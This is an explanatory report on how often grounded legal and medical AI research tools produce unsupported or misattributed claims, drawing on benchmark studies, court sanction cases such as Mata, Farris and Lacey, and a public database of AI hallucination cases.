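False premises contributed to at most 6% of each legal tool's hallucinations in the Stanford test, partly because few of the questions had one. Newer evidence from research systems is less reassuring. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* includes a few dozen false-premise questions about European data protection law and a national civil code, all written by a legal expert. For systems built on GPT-5, between 23% and 39% of the answers to these questions contained at least one unsupported statement, depending on the search method and the body of law. A typical false premise, from the study's main question set, was that data protection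 law requires companies to file their assessments in a public registry.

Someone may ask a medical question wrongly assuming that researchers know the answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) uses questions based on Cochrane reviews, which pool the research on a treatment. For 1,054 of the questions, the correct answer was that there was not enough evidence. GPT-5, given no documents, answered only 37% of these correctly. A retrieval system might do better if it found the review reporting the lack of evidence, but a search can just as easily return a small trial that seems to answer the question.

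### Real citations for claims the source does not make

A tool can take a statement from one document and attribute it to another. In the Stanford researchers' tests, Westlaw's tool generated the claim that a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure made certain deadlines "jurisdictional", which generally means courts cannot excuse a late filing. The rules contain no such paragraph. The claim seems to have come from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that is probably no longer good law.

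Magesh and colleagues suspect that one of Westlaw's precautions made some errors harder to catch. The tool may have written its answer first and then added citations, leaving out any case that KeyCite had flagged as overruled. A statement based on such a case would have stayed in the answer without its citation. In one answer, the tool gave an exception to a rule about courts of equity without citing anything. The exception's wording appeared only in a search result below the answer, a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point.

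*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) studied how models choose citations for medical answers. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 annotations of the passages, citations and answers.

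With retrieval, each model received the search's 16 highest-ranked passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question. Of the statements it supported with irrelevant passages, 95% were true, compared with 97% for relevant passages. This suggests that GPT-4o often wrote from its training and then cited whichever passage seemed closest. The definition of relevance may explain part of the effect, because the experts called a passage irrelevant if it supported none of the essential points in the model answer. Some of these passages may still have supported a minor statement.

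The models also invented some references despite retrieval. About 10% of GPT-4o's citations were not among the passages it had received, and the researchers could not find 13% of those online. For Llama, the figures were 38% and 77%. Citations the researchers could not find therefore made up roughly 1% of GPT-4o's total and 29% of Llama's.

### Why a real and relevant source may not be enough

A tool can accurately report what a real source on the right subject says and still have picked the wrong source. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A tool could correctly quote the 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases from the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, but the next part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.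 Someone who believed the 30-day answer might give up on day 40, when they could still appeal.

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that a legal claim is reliable only if it has "warrant", by which they mean that its source meets five conditions:

- It exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies to the court, the parties and the stage of the case.
- It is current on the relevant date.
- It has the legal status that the answer gives it.

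The last condition rules out presenting a dissent, an agency's web page or a trial court's decision as binding law. A lawyer may still rely on a dissent to argue that the law should change, provided the answer identifies it as a dissent and discloses the authority against it.

Medicine has no binding precedent, but most of the conditions have a medical counterpart. A trial in healthy young men may not apply to a pregnant woman, a medical society may have replaced its guideline, and an answer may present one doctor's case report as established practice. Checking only that the cited paper exists and contains the claim will miss all of these problems.

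The approach requires a legally trained person to judge each important claim, and sometimes courts disagree or no authority settles the question. Magesh and colleagues point out that an overruled case can still help a lawyer begin research, although they counted such citations as misgrounded. Taranukhin and Shwartz have so far tried their scheme on only 18 answers, which they wrote themselves. The trial showed that people can apply the labels, but it did not measure how often real tools' answers fail under them.

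### Is the search or the reading to blame?

In Kim's annotations, only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages retrieved was relevant. The search did worse on exam-style questions, finding nothing relevant for 37% of them, compared with 25% of patients' questions. Exam cases include a long medical history, and the extra details seem to have drawn the search away from the main issue.

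GPT-4o then cited only about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama only a little over a quarter. Retrieval also did not make the answers more accurate. Without retrieval, 68% of GPT-4o's answers had no factual errors, compared with 62% with it. The difference was only 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, so the result is better evidence that retrieval did not help than that it did harm.

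Wang and Chen tested more directly how well a model reads by giving it the right document. One question was whether antiplatelet drugs reduce deaths among people with leg pain caused by narrowed arteries (intermittent claudication). Without documents, GPT-4o-mini answered that they do not, but the Cochrane review had found a 24% lower risk of death. GPT-5 answered 68% of the review questions correctly without documents. The researchers then gave it 500 questions it had missed, along with different kinds of text.

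| Text supplied with previously missed questions | Share GPT-5 then answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The abstract of the review behind the question | 79% |
| The three closest abstracts from PubMed, excluding that review | 23% |
| A random abstract | 10% |

GPT-5 was evidently good at reading a short, relevant abstract. Some of its remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which another model wrote from the reviews. The researchers checked 100 entries in the key and found 8 that were not even partly consistent with the source. If that rate held across the whole key, faulty entries could account for about a quarter of the questions GPT-5 missed.

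The researchers deliberately removed the best document, so the 23% figure measures how well related papers can replace it, not how often an ordinary search succeeds. The related papers did not replace it well. GPT-5 got 10% right with an irrelevant abstract, so they probably helped with only about 13 questions in every 100.

Most errors in another medical system also seem to come from the search. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that searches in several rounds and answers medical licensing questions from images of pages. The search missed every relevant page in 36% of the system's errors, and a filter discarded a relevant page in another 20%. The model misread a relevant page in 30%, and a follow-up search went off topic in 15%. One person classified all the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain.

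*Legal RAG Bench* (2026) attributes most of the performance difference between RAG systems to the embedding model, which determines what a search by meaning finds. When the search improved, a larger share of the remaining errors came from the model that wrote the answer. This may help to explain Westlaw's errors in 2024. If a company's tool has good search but a weak answer-writing model, most of its remaining errors will come from that model misinterpreting the retrieved text, even if the tool makes fewer errors overall.

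Legal texts are probably also harder to read than the medical abstracts in Wang and Chen's test. An abstract states its conclusion in a few sentences, while a court opinion may run to dozens of pages and include rejected arguments as well as the ruling.

### From wrong claims to wrong answers

*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) introduces ClaimRAG-LAW, a set of 317 legal questions for measuring search and writing separately. Of these, 149 are in English about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and 168 are in French about Luxembourg's civil law. Software generated the questions and answers, and a legal expert reviewed them.

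The researchers combined two search methods with four language models to make eight systems, none of which is a commercial product. One method, BM25, matches keywords, and the other, E5, uses embeddings. BM25 found support for about 83% of the points in the model answers on the GDPR but only 65% of those on civil law. Llama's rate of unsupported claims was 4.6% on the GDPR and 17.9% on civil law. Poor search probably contributed to this difference, but the language and the type of law also differed.

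*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026) reports error rates by claim and by answer. GPT-5 with BM25 retrieval had the lowest claim-level error rate on the GDPR, about 1.5%, and its answers averaged 17.9 claims. If errors were independent, about 24% of its answers (1 − 0.985^17.9) would contain at least one error. The measured rate was 20.1%.

| System and questions | Wrong claims | Claims per answer | Flawed answers, predicted | Flawed answers, measured |
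|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with GPT-5, GDPR | 1.5% | 17.9 | 24% | 20.1% |
| E5 with GPT-5, GDPR | 5.6% | 9.5 | 42% | 36.2% |
| E5 with Llama, GDPR | 9.5% | 9.2 | 60% | 48.3% |
| BM25 with Llama, civil law | 17.9% | 6.1 | 70% | 45.8% |

The predictions are too high because errors cluster. On the GDPR, BM25 with GPT-5 gave 149 answers, of which 30 were flawed. Those 30 contained 51 wrong claims in total. If the wrong claims had been spread randomly across all 149 answers, about 36 answers would have contained one and about 7 would have contained two or more. The actual counts were 15 with one and 15 with two or more.

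One would expect errors to cluster if they share a cause. When the search misses the governing article or the model bases its answer on a false premise, every statement that depends on that article or premise may be wrong. Differences in length also contribute slightly to the clustering, because long answers have room for more errors.

The errors are more clustered than the gap between 24% and 20% suggests. The 1.5% figure averages the error rates of individual answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Dividing the 51 wrong claims by the total number of claims gives about 1.9%, which would predict flaws in 29% of answers rather than 24%.

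All these rates leave out some of the errors that matter most to a lawyer. Das and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if neither the model answer nor any retrieved passage supports it, so a claim copied faithfully from the wrong passage does not count. Lexis+ AI's use of *Casey* would probably not count either, because the opinion it cited did describe the undue burden test.

The researchers also report how many answers contain a claim that contradicts the reference text. For BM25 with GPT-5 on civil law, 16.6% did, twice the 8.3% that contained a hallucinated claim. The difference presumably includes false claims that a retrieved passage appeared to support. However, software made these judgments, and Das and colleagues found it weak at detecting contradictions.

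### Whether stronger models and agents remove the causes

The best 2026 evidence in law only partly supports the expectation that stronger models and agents will make fewer errors. *Legal Research Bench*, by Drozdov, Chen and colleagues at Vals AI (2026), tested 13 general-purpose models released between February and June 2026, but not the legal products that law firms buy. Practicing attorneys wrote 413 research questions and listed the points that a correct answer had to contain. Each model worked as an agent that could search the web and a free database of court opinions, open documents and return to what it had saved.

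Retrieval raised the share of questions that Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer, answered fully correctly from 8.7% to 42.9%. Every model with retrieval tools outscored every model without them. This looks very different from Kim's result, but Kim's older models received a single batch of mostly irrelevant passages, while these agents could choose what to read. The attorneys also wrote their questions around unfamiliar facts, so the models could answer less from memory.

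The best model still failed to give a fully correct answer to 57% of the questions. An answer failed if it left out any required point, so this is not a hallucination rate, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85% of the available credit. Across all models, though, about 41% of the failures involved a missing or wrong central point. In 4.3% of all attempts, the answer met every requirement but had a citation that was invalid or led to the wrong authority.

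The language model GPT-5.4 did the grading. In a test, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87% of the points, slightly more often than the attorneys agreed with one another.

Agents had the most trouble when authorities conflicted or several bodies of law overlapped. They answered 20% of these questions fully correctly, compared with 30% of the others, and the gap appeared for every model. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average. This suggests that agents can often find the later case that overruled an earlier one, even without a citator such as KeyCite or Shepard's. That weakens one of the vendors' arguments for their own collections. A citator might still help, because the agents failed most of those questions.

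Models that searched more did not give better answers. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 and answered only 15.5% of the questions fully correctly. Weak models may search more because they have difficulty answering, so extra searches may still help an individual model.

On a question about a company that had leased faulty refrigerated trailers, Kimi K2.6 made 174 calls and included every required point but cited no authority. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 calls and cited eight valid authorities but missed one required point. A lawyer could not have relied on either answer without more work.

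Follow-up searches may also miss the same sources as the original query. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) reports on agents that looked for scientific papers outside law and medicine. About half of the right papers never appeared in any of an agent's searches, and the first search found about two-thirds of the papers that did appear. Later searches sometimes recovered a missing paper, but they could also narrow to a subtopic and miss papers outside it.

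A stronger model can make some errors less often and others more often. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* reports that, with E5 search on the GDPR questions, GPT-5 gave more answers with an unsupported claim than GPT-4 did (36% against 20%), but fewer with a claim that contradicted the reference text (5% against 11%). GPT-5 also wrote longer answers, which gave it more chances to add something unsupported. Its results are arguably still better for a lawyer, because an unsupported claim may be true.

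Developers can use another agent to check the citations, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) finds that such agents are still unreliable, especially with long documents. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a research agent that scores its sources and records where they disagree, but warns that citations can still depart from what the sources say. The paper recommends that people check the agent's drafts before using them in medicine or law.

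## What court sanctions show about grounded tools

If nobody catches an AI tool's error during drafting, it can reach a judge, who can order the lawyer to name the tool and can compare the brief with the sources it cites. Court records can't establish an error rate for any product, and most orders don't identify the tool. In at least one case, though, a federal appeals court traced false quotations and misdescribed holdings to a grounded legal product.

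### From *Mata* to more than 2,000 cases

*Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, involved a tool that did no retrieval. Two New York lawyers were representing a man who had sued an airline over an injury. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they asked ChatGPT, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they presented as the text of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

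*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Damien Charlotin, is the most widely cited public record of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether hallucinations were a real problem in court (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, and 2,334 cases by November 23.

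Charlotin includes a case if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party relied on material that AI had hallucinated. He also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. A separate British tracker, Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 cases in October 2026, including suspected ones.

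Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026 and counted the American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Most of the rest involved experts, judges or prosecutors. People without a lawyer presumably rarely subscribe to Westlaw or Lexis, so the lawyers' cases are more useful for judging grounded tools.

### Which tools the orders name

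Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analyzed 114 American cases involving lawyers, all decided by October 7, 2025. Vaquill made its count a year later from the field where Charlotin records the tool.

| | Pfefferkorn, to October 2025 | Vaquill, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American cases involving lawyers | 114 | 587 |
| Cases that name a tool | 34 (30%) | 117 (20%) |
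| ChatGPT or another GPT model | 18 | About 57 |
| Claude | 5 | 14 |
| Copilot | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 5 |
| Products sold to lawyers | Westlaw 6, Lexis 3, CoCounsel 1 | Roughly 30 to 40 |

Some cases name several tools. In the later count, Charlotin marked the tool as "Implied" in 321 cases and "Unidentified" in 145, so the tool that produced the error is not publicly known in about four cases out of five.

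When an order names a tool, it is most often a general-purpose chatbot, and AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes the same pattern. In Vaquill's count, legal products appear in roughly 26% to 34% of the cases that name a tool, or 5% to 7% of all the lawyers' cases. These products include drafting software such as Spellbook as well as grounded research tools.

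These shares do not show that legal products are safer than ChatGPT, because nobody has published figures on how often lawyers use each. If lawyers used ChatGPT twice as often as legal products for briefs, and both were equally error-prone, ChatGPT would still appear about twice as often.

The same problem affects Pfefferkorn's finding that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had 25 or fewer lawyers. Small practices account for much of the American legal profession, so they would make up most of the list even if they were no more careless than large firms. Large firms may also have staff who check citations before filing.

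### A CoCounsel draft in the Sixth Circuit

The best-documented failure of a grounded product in court appears in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). The lawyer named a single tool and admitted that it had produced the errors, and the judges compared his briefs with the sources.

John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case and was appealing an increase in his sentencing level for playing a leading role. His lawyer, whom the trial court had appointed at public expense, had practiced for 40 years without being disciplined. A staff member uploaded trial court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the main brief. The lawyer then spent six hours adding to the draft in the same file. He used the same process for the reply brief.

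The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they checked its citations, they found three quotations that did not appear in the sources. The brief also misdescribed the holdings of two of the court's own cases.

| Source cited | What the brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary to the federal Sentencing Guidelines | It states that mere presence or knowledge does not make someone a participant | The quotation is not in the commentary |
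| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | The court reversed an increase on similar facts, because merely facilitating a crime is not enough | The court upheld the increase, and the quotation is not in the opinion |
| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | The court removed an increase because there was no evidence that the defendant directed anyone | The court removed it over a counting method irrelevant to Farris, the defendant had conceded directing others, and the quotation is not in the opinion |

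All three sources exist, so a check for fabricated citations would have found nothing wrong. The judges held that citing real authorities did not excuse the lawyer. Six hours of editing did not help because he did not compare the draft with its sources. Looking up the two opinions and one passage of commentary would probably have taken less than an hour.

The court removed the lawyer from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal. It referred him to its chief judge for possible discipline and sent the opinion to the trial court and the Kentucky bar. Farris had done nothing wrong in the appeal, but he had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs before the court would consider his sentence.

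The lawyer's office acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and the judges demanded an explanation on February 23, 2026, so the case concerns a version sold between those dates, not the agent that Thomson Reuters released in August 2026. The judges did not determine whether the drafting function had searched Westlaw or worked only from the uploaded documents. If it did no search, the model may have written the quotations from its weights, even though the product came from a company that sells grounded research. A lawyer new to the software could easily miss that no search had been done.

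The Sixth Circuit cited the study by Magesh and colleagues to support its warning that lawyers must understand a tool's risks "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

### Several tools in *Lacey v. State Farm*

The insurance case *Lacey v. State Farm* is weaker evidence about grounded tools because the lawyer responsible had used several. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle a dispute over documents, described the events in a 2025 order filed in the Central District of California.

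A lawyer at the firm Ellis George used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates without telling them how he had made it. They put the material into a ten-page brief, and apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. The brief also attributed a long, helpful quotation to a real case, *National Steel Products*, but Wilner could not find it in the opinion on Westlaw.

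Wilner emailed the lawyers about two citations he could not confirm. They removed those two, but their revised brief still contained about half a dozen AI-generated errors. An associate thanked him for catching citations that had been "inadvertently included" but did not mention AI. Wilner learned of its use only after he ordered a fuller explanation.

The lawyer who wrote the outline named CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini in his declaration, according to the ABA Journal. Wilner did not determine which tool produced which error. Invented cases are typical of a general-purpose model working without documents, so Gemini plausibly produced the two invented cases, but this is a guess.

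The lawyers' side pointed out that the brief's statements of the law were roughly right. Wilner called this a "pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense". A New York appeals court rejected a similar argument in *Deutsche Bank National Trust Co. v. LeTennier*, where a lawyer said the faulty citations did not matter to the main issues. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the judges replied, "They are important to us". These courts took a similar view to the Stanford researchers, who count a correct statement with the wrong source as a hallucination.

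Wilner struck the briefs and denied Lacey's lawyers the documents they had been seeking. He ordered the two firms to pay $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 toward the other side's costs, a total of $31,100. Lacey did not have to pay, but she lost the dispute over the documents because of her lawyers' mistake.

### Other cases that name legal products

Later cases have implicated other legal products, with varying degrees of proof:

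- **Westlaw.** In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided on October 2, 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, according to Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*.
- **Fastcase.** An Indiana federal court fined a lawyer $2,000 in May 2026 over two invented cases in *Davis v. Marion County Juvenile Detention Center*. Charlotin lists the legal research service Fastcase as the only tool. The same month, a Mississippi court admonished a lawyer who had used both Fastcase and Google's AI.
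- **Casetext and vLex.** The lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian*, a Fifth Circuit case from February 2026, named both among her sources. The court did not find which of her sources had produced the errors, according to Vaquill.
- **Lexis+ AI.** The lawyer fined $3,500 after relying on LexisNexis's claim of "hallucination-free" citations belongs on this list too.

A lawyer's account of the tools may also be untrue. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case before Judge Katherine Polk Failla, a defendant's brief cited about 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. The defendant's lawyer testified that he found his cases through Google and vLex, then had vLex or Paxton AI, another legal product, check the citations. He said this check introduced errors that he mistook for corrections.

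Failla did not believe him, largely because his account was incoherent. She concluded that AI had generated the false citations and that he had never checked them, but she did not identify the tool. Treating the case as evidence against vLex or Paxton would mean relying on an explanation that she rejected.

The lawyer said he had used NotebookLM to review his written response to the court. The response included a quotation attributed to *Mata* that came from a law firm's article about the case. The judge made no finding that NotebookLM had caused the error.

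### Errors that reach judges' own orders

Judges and opposing lawyers also check briefs, but they too sometimes miss errors. On May 28, 2026, a California appeals court reversed a judgment in *H.C. v. Contreras*. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used an invented case and a misstated legal rule, both hallucinated. The AI tool involved is unknown. In the two federal rulings that judges withdrew in July 2025, by contrast, staff in the judges' own chambers had used the AI tools.

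Wilner nearly made the same mistake in *Lacey*, writing that he had almost included the "bogus materials" in an order. He found the brief's authorities persuasive and discovered the problem only because he looked them up to learn more.

Courts have begun to criticize lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's invented citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the other side's cases, according to the ABA Journal. The court wrote that it should not be the "last line of defense". If lawyers check their opponents' briefs more often as a result, courts will record more cases of invented citations even if the number of faulty filings stays the same.

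### From a training course to an indefinite suspension

Most penalties are milder than those that make the news. Vaquill found that 116 (20%) of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction and 158 (27%) recorded a payment of more than $1. The median payment was $3,000, less than the fine in *Mata*, and 69 payments were for $5,000 or more. The payments include fines and legal costs paid to the other side.

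Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal judge in Maine sanctioned a lawyer only by ordering her to take a course on generative AI and set up procedures at her firm. By contrast, the Fifth Circuit fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* $2,500.

Judges also sanction lawyers who sign a colleague's work without checking it. In a case involving the company Lexos, a judge in the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed the faulty filings had violated the federal rule requiring a reasonable inquiry before signing. She sanctioned four of them. The lawyer who took responsibility paid $5,000 and lost his admission to the court, two others paid $3,000 each, and the fourth paid $1,000, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*.

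Larger sums usually reflect the other side's legal costs. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that at the end of 2025 a court in Cook County, Illinois, ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the lawyer's firm to pay $49,500 over a brief that misrepresented 14 legal propositions. The largest figure in Vaquill's count of lawyers' cases is $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. There, someone had deleted the invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support, and the court called this a coverup.

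Courts can also limit a lawyer's right to practice. A federal judge barred a California attorney from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay costs of up to $10,000, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. Three weeks before *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit had punished unverified citations in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. Demir lists *Whiting* among appellate decisions that imposed fees, fines and bar referrals.

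The penalty in *Flycatcher* was among the harshest for a client. After the lawyer filed false citations in three submissions, two of them after the court had questioned him, Judge Failla entered a default judgment against the company he represented. The company lost the case without a ruling on the arguments in its motion to dismiss.

Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney on November 24, 2026. She had cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city. When a federal court asked for copies, she submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, and she did not admit using AI until the judge questioned her at a hearing. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the suspension was also for other ethics violations. The disciplinary complaint covered five client matters, and a couple had won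 a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her over a roof dispute.

### Whether sanctions deter

Wilner chose the sanctions in *Lacey* largely to deter other lawyers. He accepted that those involved would not repeat the mistake, but reasoned that others would avoid unchecked AI research if a client could lose a motion or a case because of it. Nine months later, the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem "is getting worse—not better". *Who Checks the Citations?* reports more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, with the number growing annually despite predictions that sanctions would deter careless filers.

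American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. They had already reached 361 by early October 2026. The earliest figures are probably too low, because Charlotin did not start collecting cases until April 2025. The growth since then still does not show that sanctions failed, because the number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share filed with an error × share of those errors that courts detect and discuss

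Sanctions are mainly supposed to reduce the share of AI-assisted filings that contain an error. Suppose these filings tripled in a year and the share of errors that courts detect rose by half. If lawyers were no more careful, there would be 4.5 times as many recorded cases. If recorded cases only doubled, the share of filings with an error would have fallen by more than half, even though headlines would report twice as many cases.

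People who represent themselves are a rough comparison group for lawyers. They have no license to lose, and New York judges have avoided imposing large fines on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). If professional penalties strongly deterred lawyers, cases involving lawyers' AI mistakes should have grown much more slowly than those involving self-represented people.

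| American cases in the database | October 2025 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 117 | 587 | 5.0-fold |
| People representing themselves | 160 | 885 | 5.5-fold |

The difference is small. The October 2025 figures come from Pfefferkorn's download and include three cases she later removed from the lawyers' group, which Vaquill defined slightly differently. The two groups may also have adopted AI at different rates, and self-represented people can still lose a case over false citations. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence against a strong deterrent effect.

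The worldwide figures began to fall in 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by November 23. Some of this decline could disappear as he finds more decisions from recent months. But the growth of the whole database also slowed, from about five cases a day between mid-May and October 10 to about three and a half a day over the following six weeks.

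Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. The evidence on models is mixed. According to Demir, *Who Checks the Citations?* found that GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Better search may have helped even if the models did not improve consistently. Sanctions may also have contributed, and judges may have become less inclined to discuss a now familiar problem at length.

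The cause is harder to identify because the database records the date of the court's decision, which can come months after the filing. In *Flycatcher*, for example, the lawyer filed the first faulty brief in June 2025, and the default judgment came in 2026. A fall in decisions during the third quarter of 2026 may therefore reflect greater care, or better tools, much earlier in the year.

The typical penalty also gives a lawyer little financial reason to check a filing. If courts detected one faulty filing in ten (an invented rate) and imposed a median payment of $3,000 in a quarter of those cases, the expected cost of a faulty filing would be $75, less than most lawyers charge for an hour. Embarrassment, lost clients and possible suspension probably matter more than the money.

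Judges have been much more consistent about rewarding honesty after an error is discovered. The Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher* that it would probably have imposed lesser sanctions if the lawyer had been more forthcoming, and the Ninth Circuit made a similar comment in *LNU*. Wilner spared the individual lawyers in *Lacey* because he found their apologies sincere. This gives lawyers a stronger incentive to admit errors quickly than to check every cited case before filing.

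A warning does not always change an individual's behavior either. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four within 30 days. The Ohio attorney had agreed to pay a $7,500 federal penalty at $250 a month, but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

### What the database cannot show

The number of cases in the database cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers prepare with AI, either overall or with each product. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right about the number of cases courts have recorded, but the database does not include errors that nobody noticed.

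Courts probably miss the errors most typical of grounded tools more often than any others, because spotting a misdescribed case requires reading it. Demir found that on October 19, 2026, 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. Courts evidently catch such errors, though they may often do so only after finding a more obvious one.

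Charlotin's entries for May 19 to 29, 2026 support this. More than half of the 50 decisions listed involved a misrepresented case or rule. In all but one of those, the court also found an invented authority or a false quotation. If misdescribed holdings often occur without an invented case or quotation to draw attention to them, most of them probably go unnoticed.

Even when a court notices a misdescribed case, it may not be able to tell whether AI was responsible, since lawyers also misread cases themselves. If the brief in *Farris* had carried an ordinary file name and contained no false quotations, its treatment of *Washington* and *Anthony* might have passed for a human's careless work, and the case would probably not have entered the database.

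Judges could fill some of these gaps by asking more specific questions. In its *Farris* order, the Sixth Circuit asked who wrote the briefs, whether they had used generative AI and how they had checked the citations. It did not ask which of the product's functions had produced the draft or whether that function had searched a legal database. The answers would have shown whether retrieval had failed or never taken place.

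## Whether professionals catch errors before they cause harm

Vendors and courts both rely on users to catch a tool's mistakes, but experiments give some reason to doubt that they will. Physicians given wrong advice did clearly worse than those given good advice, even after training in evaluating AI output. Law students who used a grounded tool submitted about as many hallucinations as students without AI, but the numbers were very small. Nobody appears to have measured how often practicing lawyers or physicians catch errors in the products they use.

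How often users catch errors matters as much as how often the tool makes them. If a tool errs in a share *e* of its answers and users catch a share *c* of those errors, the share of answers with an uncaught error is *e* × (1 − *c*). Suppose a tool errs in 10% of answers and users catch 80% of the errors, leaving uncaught errors in 2% of answers. If the next version errs in only 4% of answers, but users trust it more and catch only 40% of the errors, the share with uncaught errors rises to 2.4%. These rates are invented, but they show how a more accurate tool could lead to more uncaught errors.

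### Law students using Vincent AI

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested the tool and its user together in a randomized trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*. The results, first released as a working paper in March 2025, came from 127 upper-level students at the Minnesota and Michigan law schools. According to Michigan Law (2025), working lawyers helped develop the six tasks, which included writing a client email, drafting a legal memo and analyzing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a general-purpose reasoning model, and two with the 2024 version of Vincent AI, the retrieval tool that Clio now sells.

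The table gives the working paper's results, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). The count of hallucinations without AI comes from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from the company that owned Vincent at the time.

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of the six tasks | | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved, on five of the six tasks | | 14–37% | 12–28% |
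| Hallucinations in all the finished work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

AI mostly improved the clarity, organization and professionalism of the students' work. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, with a clear gain only when students used o1-preview to analyze a single document. Better writing could therefore make a supervising lawyer less suspicious of work that is not reliably more accurate.

vLex advertised that Vincent produced "even fewer" hallucinations than humans, but the difference was one hallucination. Students completed about 254 assignments under each condition, so the counts amount to roughly one hallucination per 85 assignments with Vincent, 64 without AI and 23 with o1-preview. Even the gap between Vincent and o1-preview is uncertain. If both tools led to hallucinations equally often, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would still occur about 6% of the time. Schwarcz and colleagues are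 more careful than vLex in the published article, where they write only that Vincent avoids adding hallucinations.

The researchers counted the errors left in the finished work, so the result does not show how many the students caught. Vincent may have made few errors, or it may have made many that students removed. The time savings are more favorable to vendors because they already include any time the students spent checking, though some of the savings may have come from students skipping the checks.

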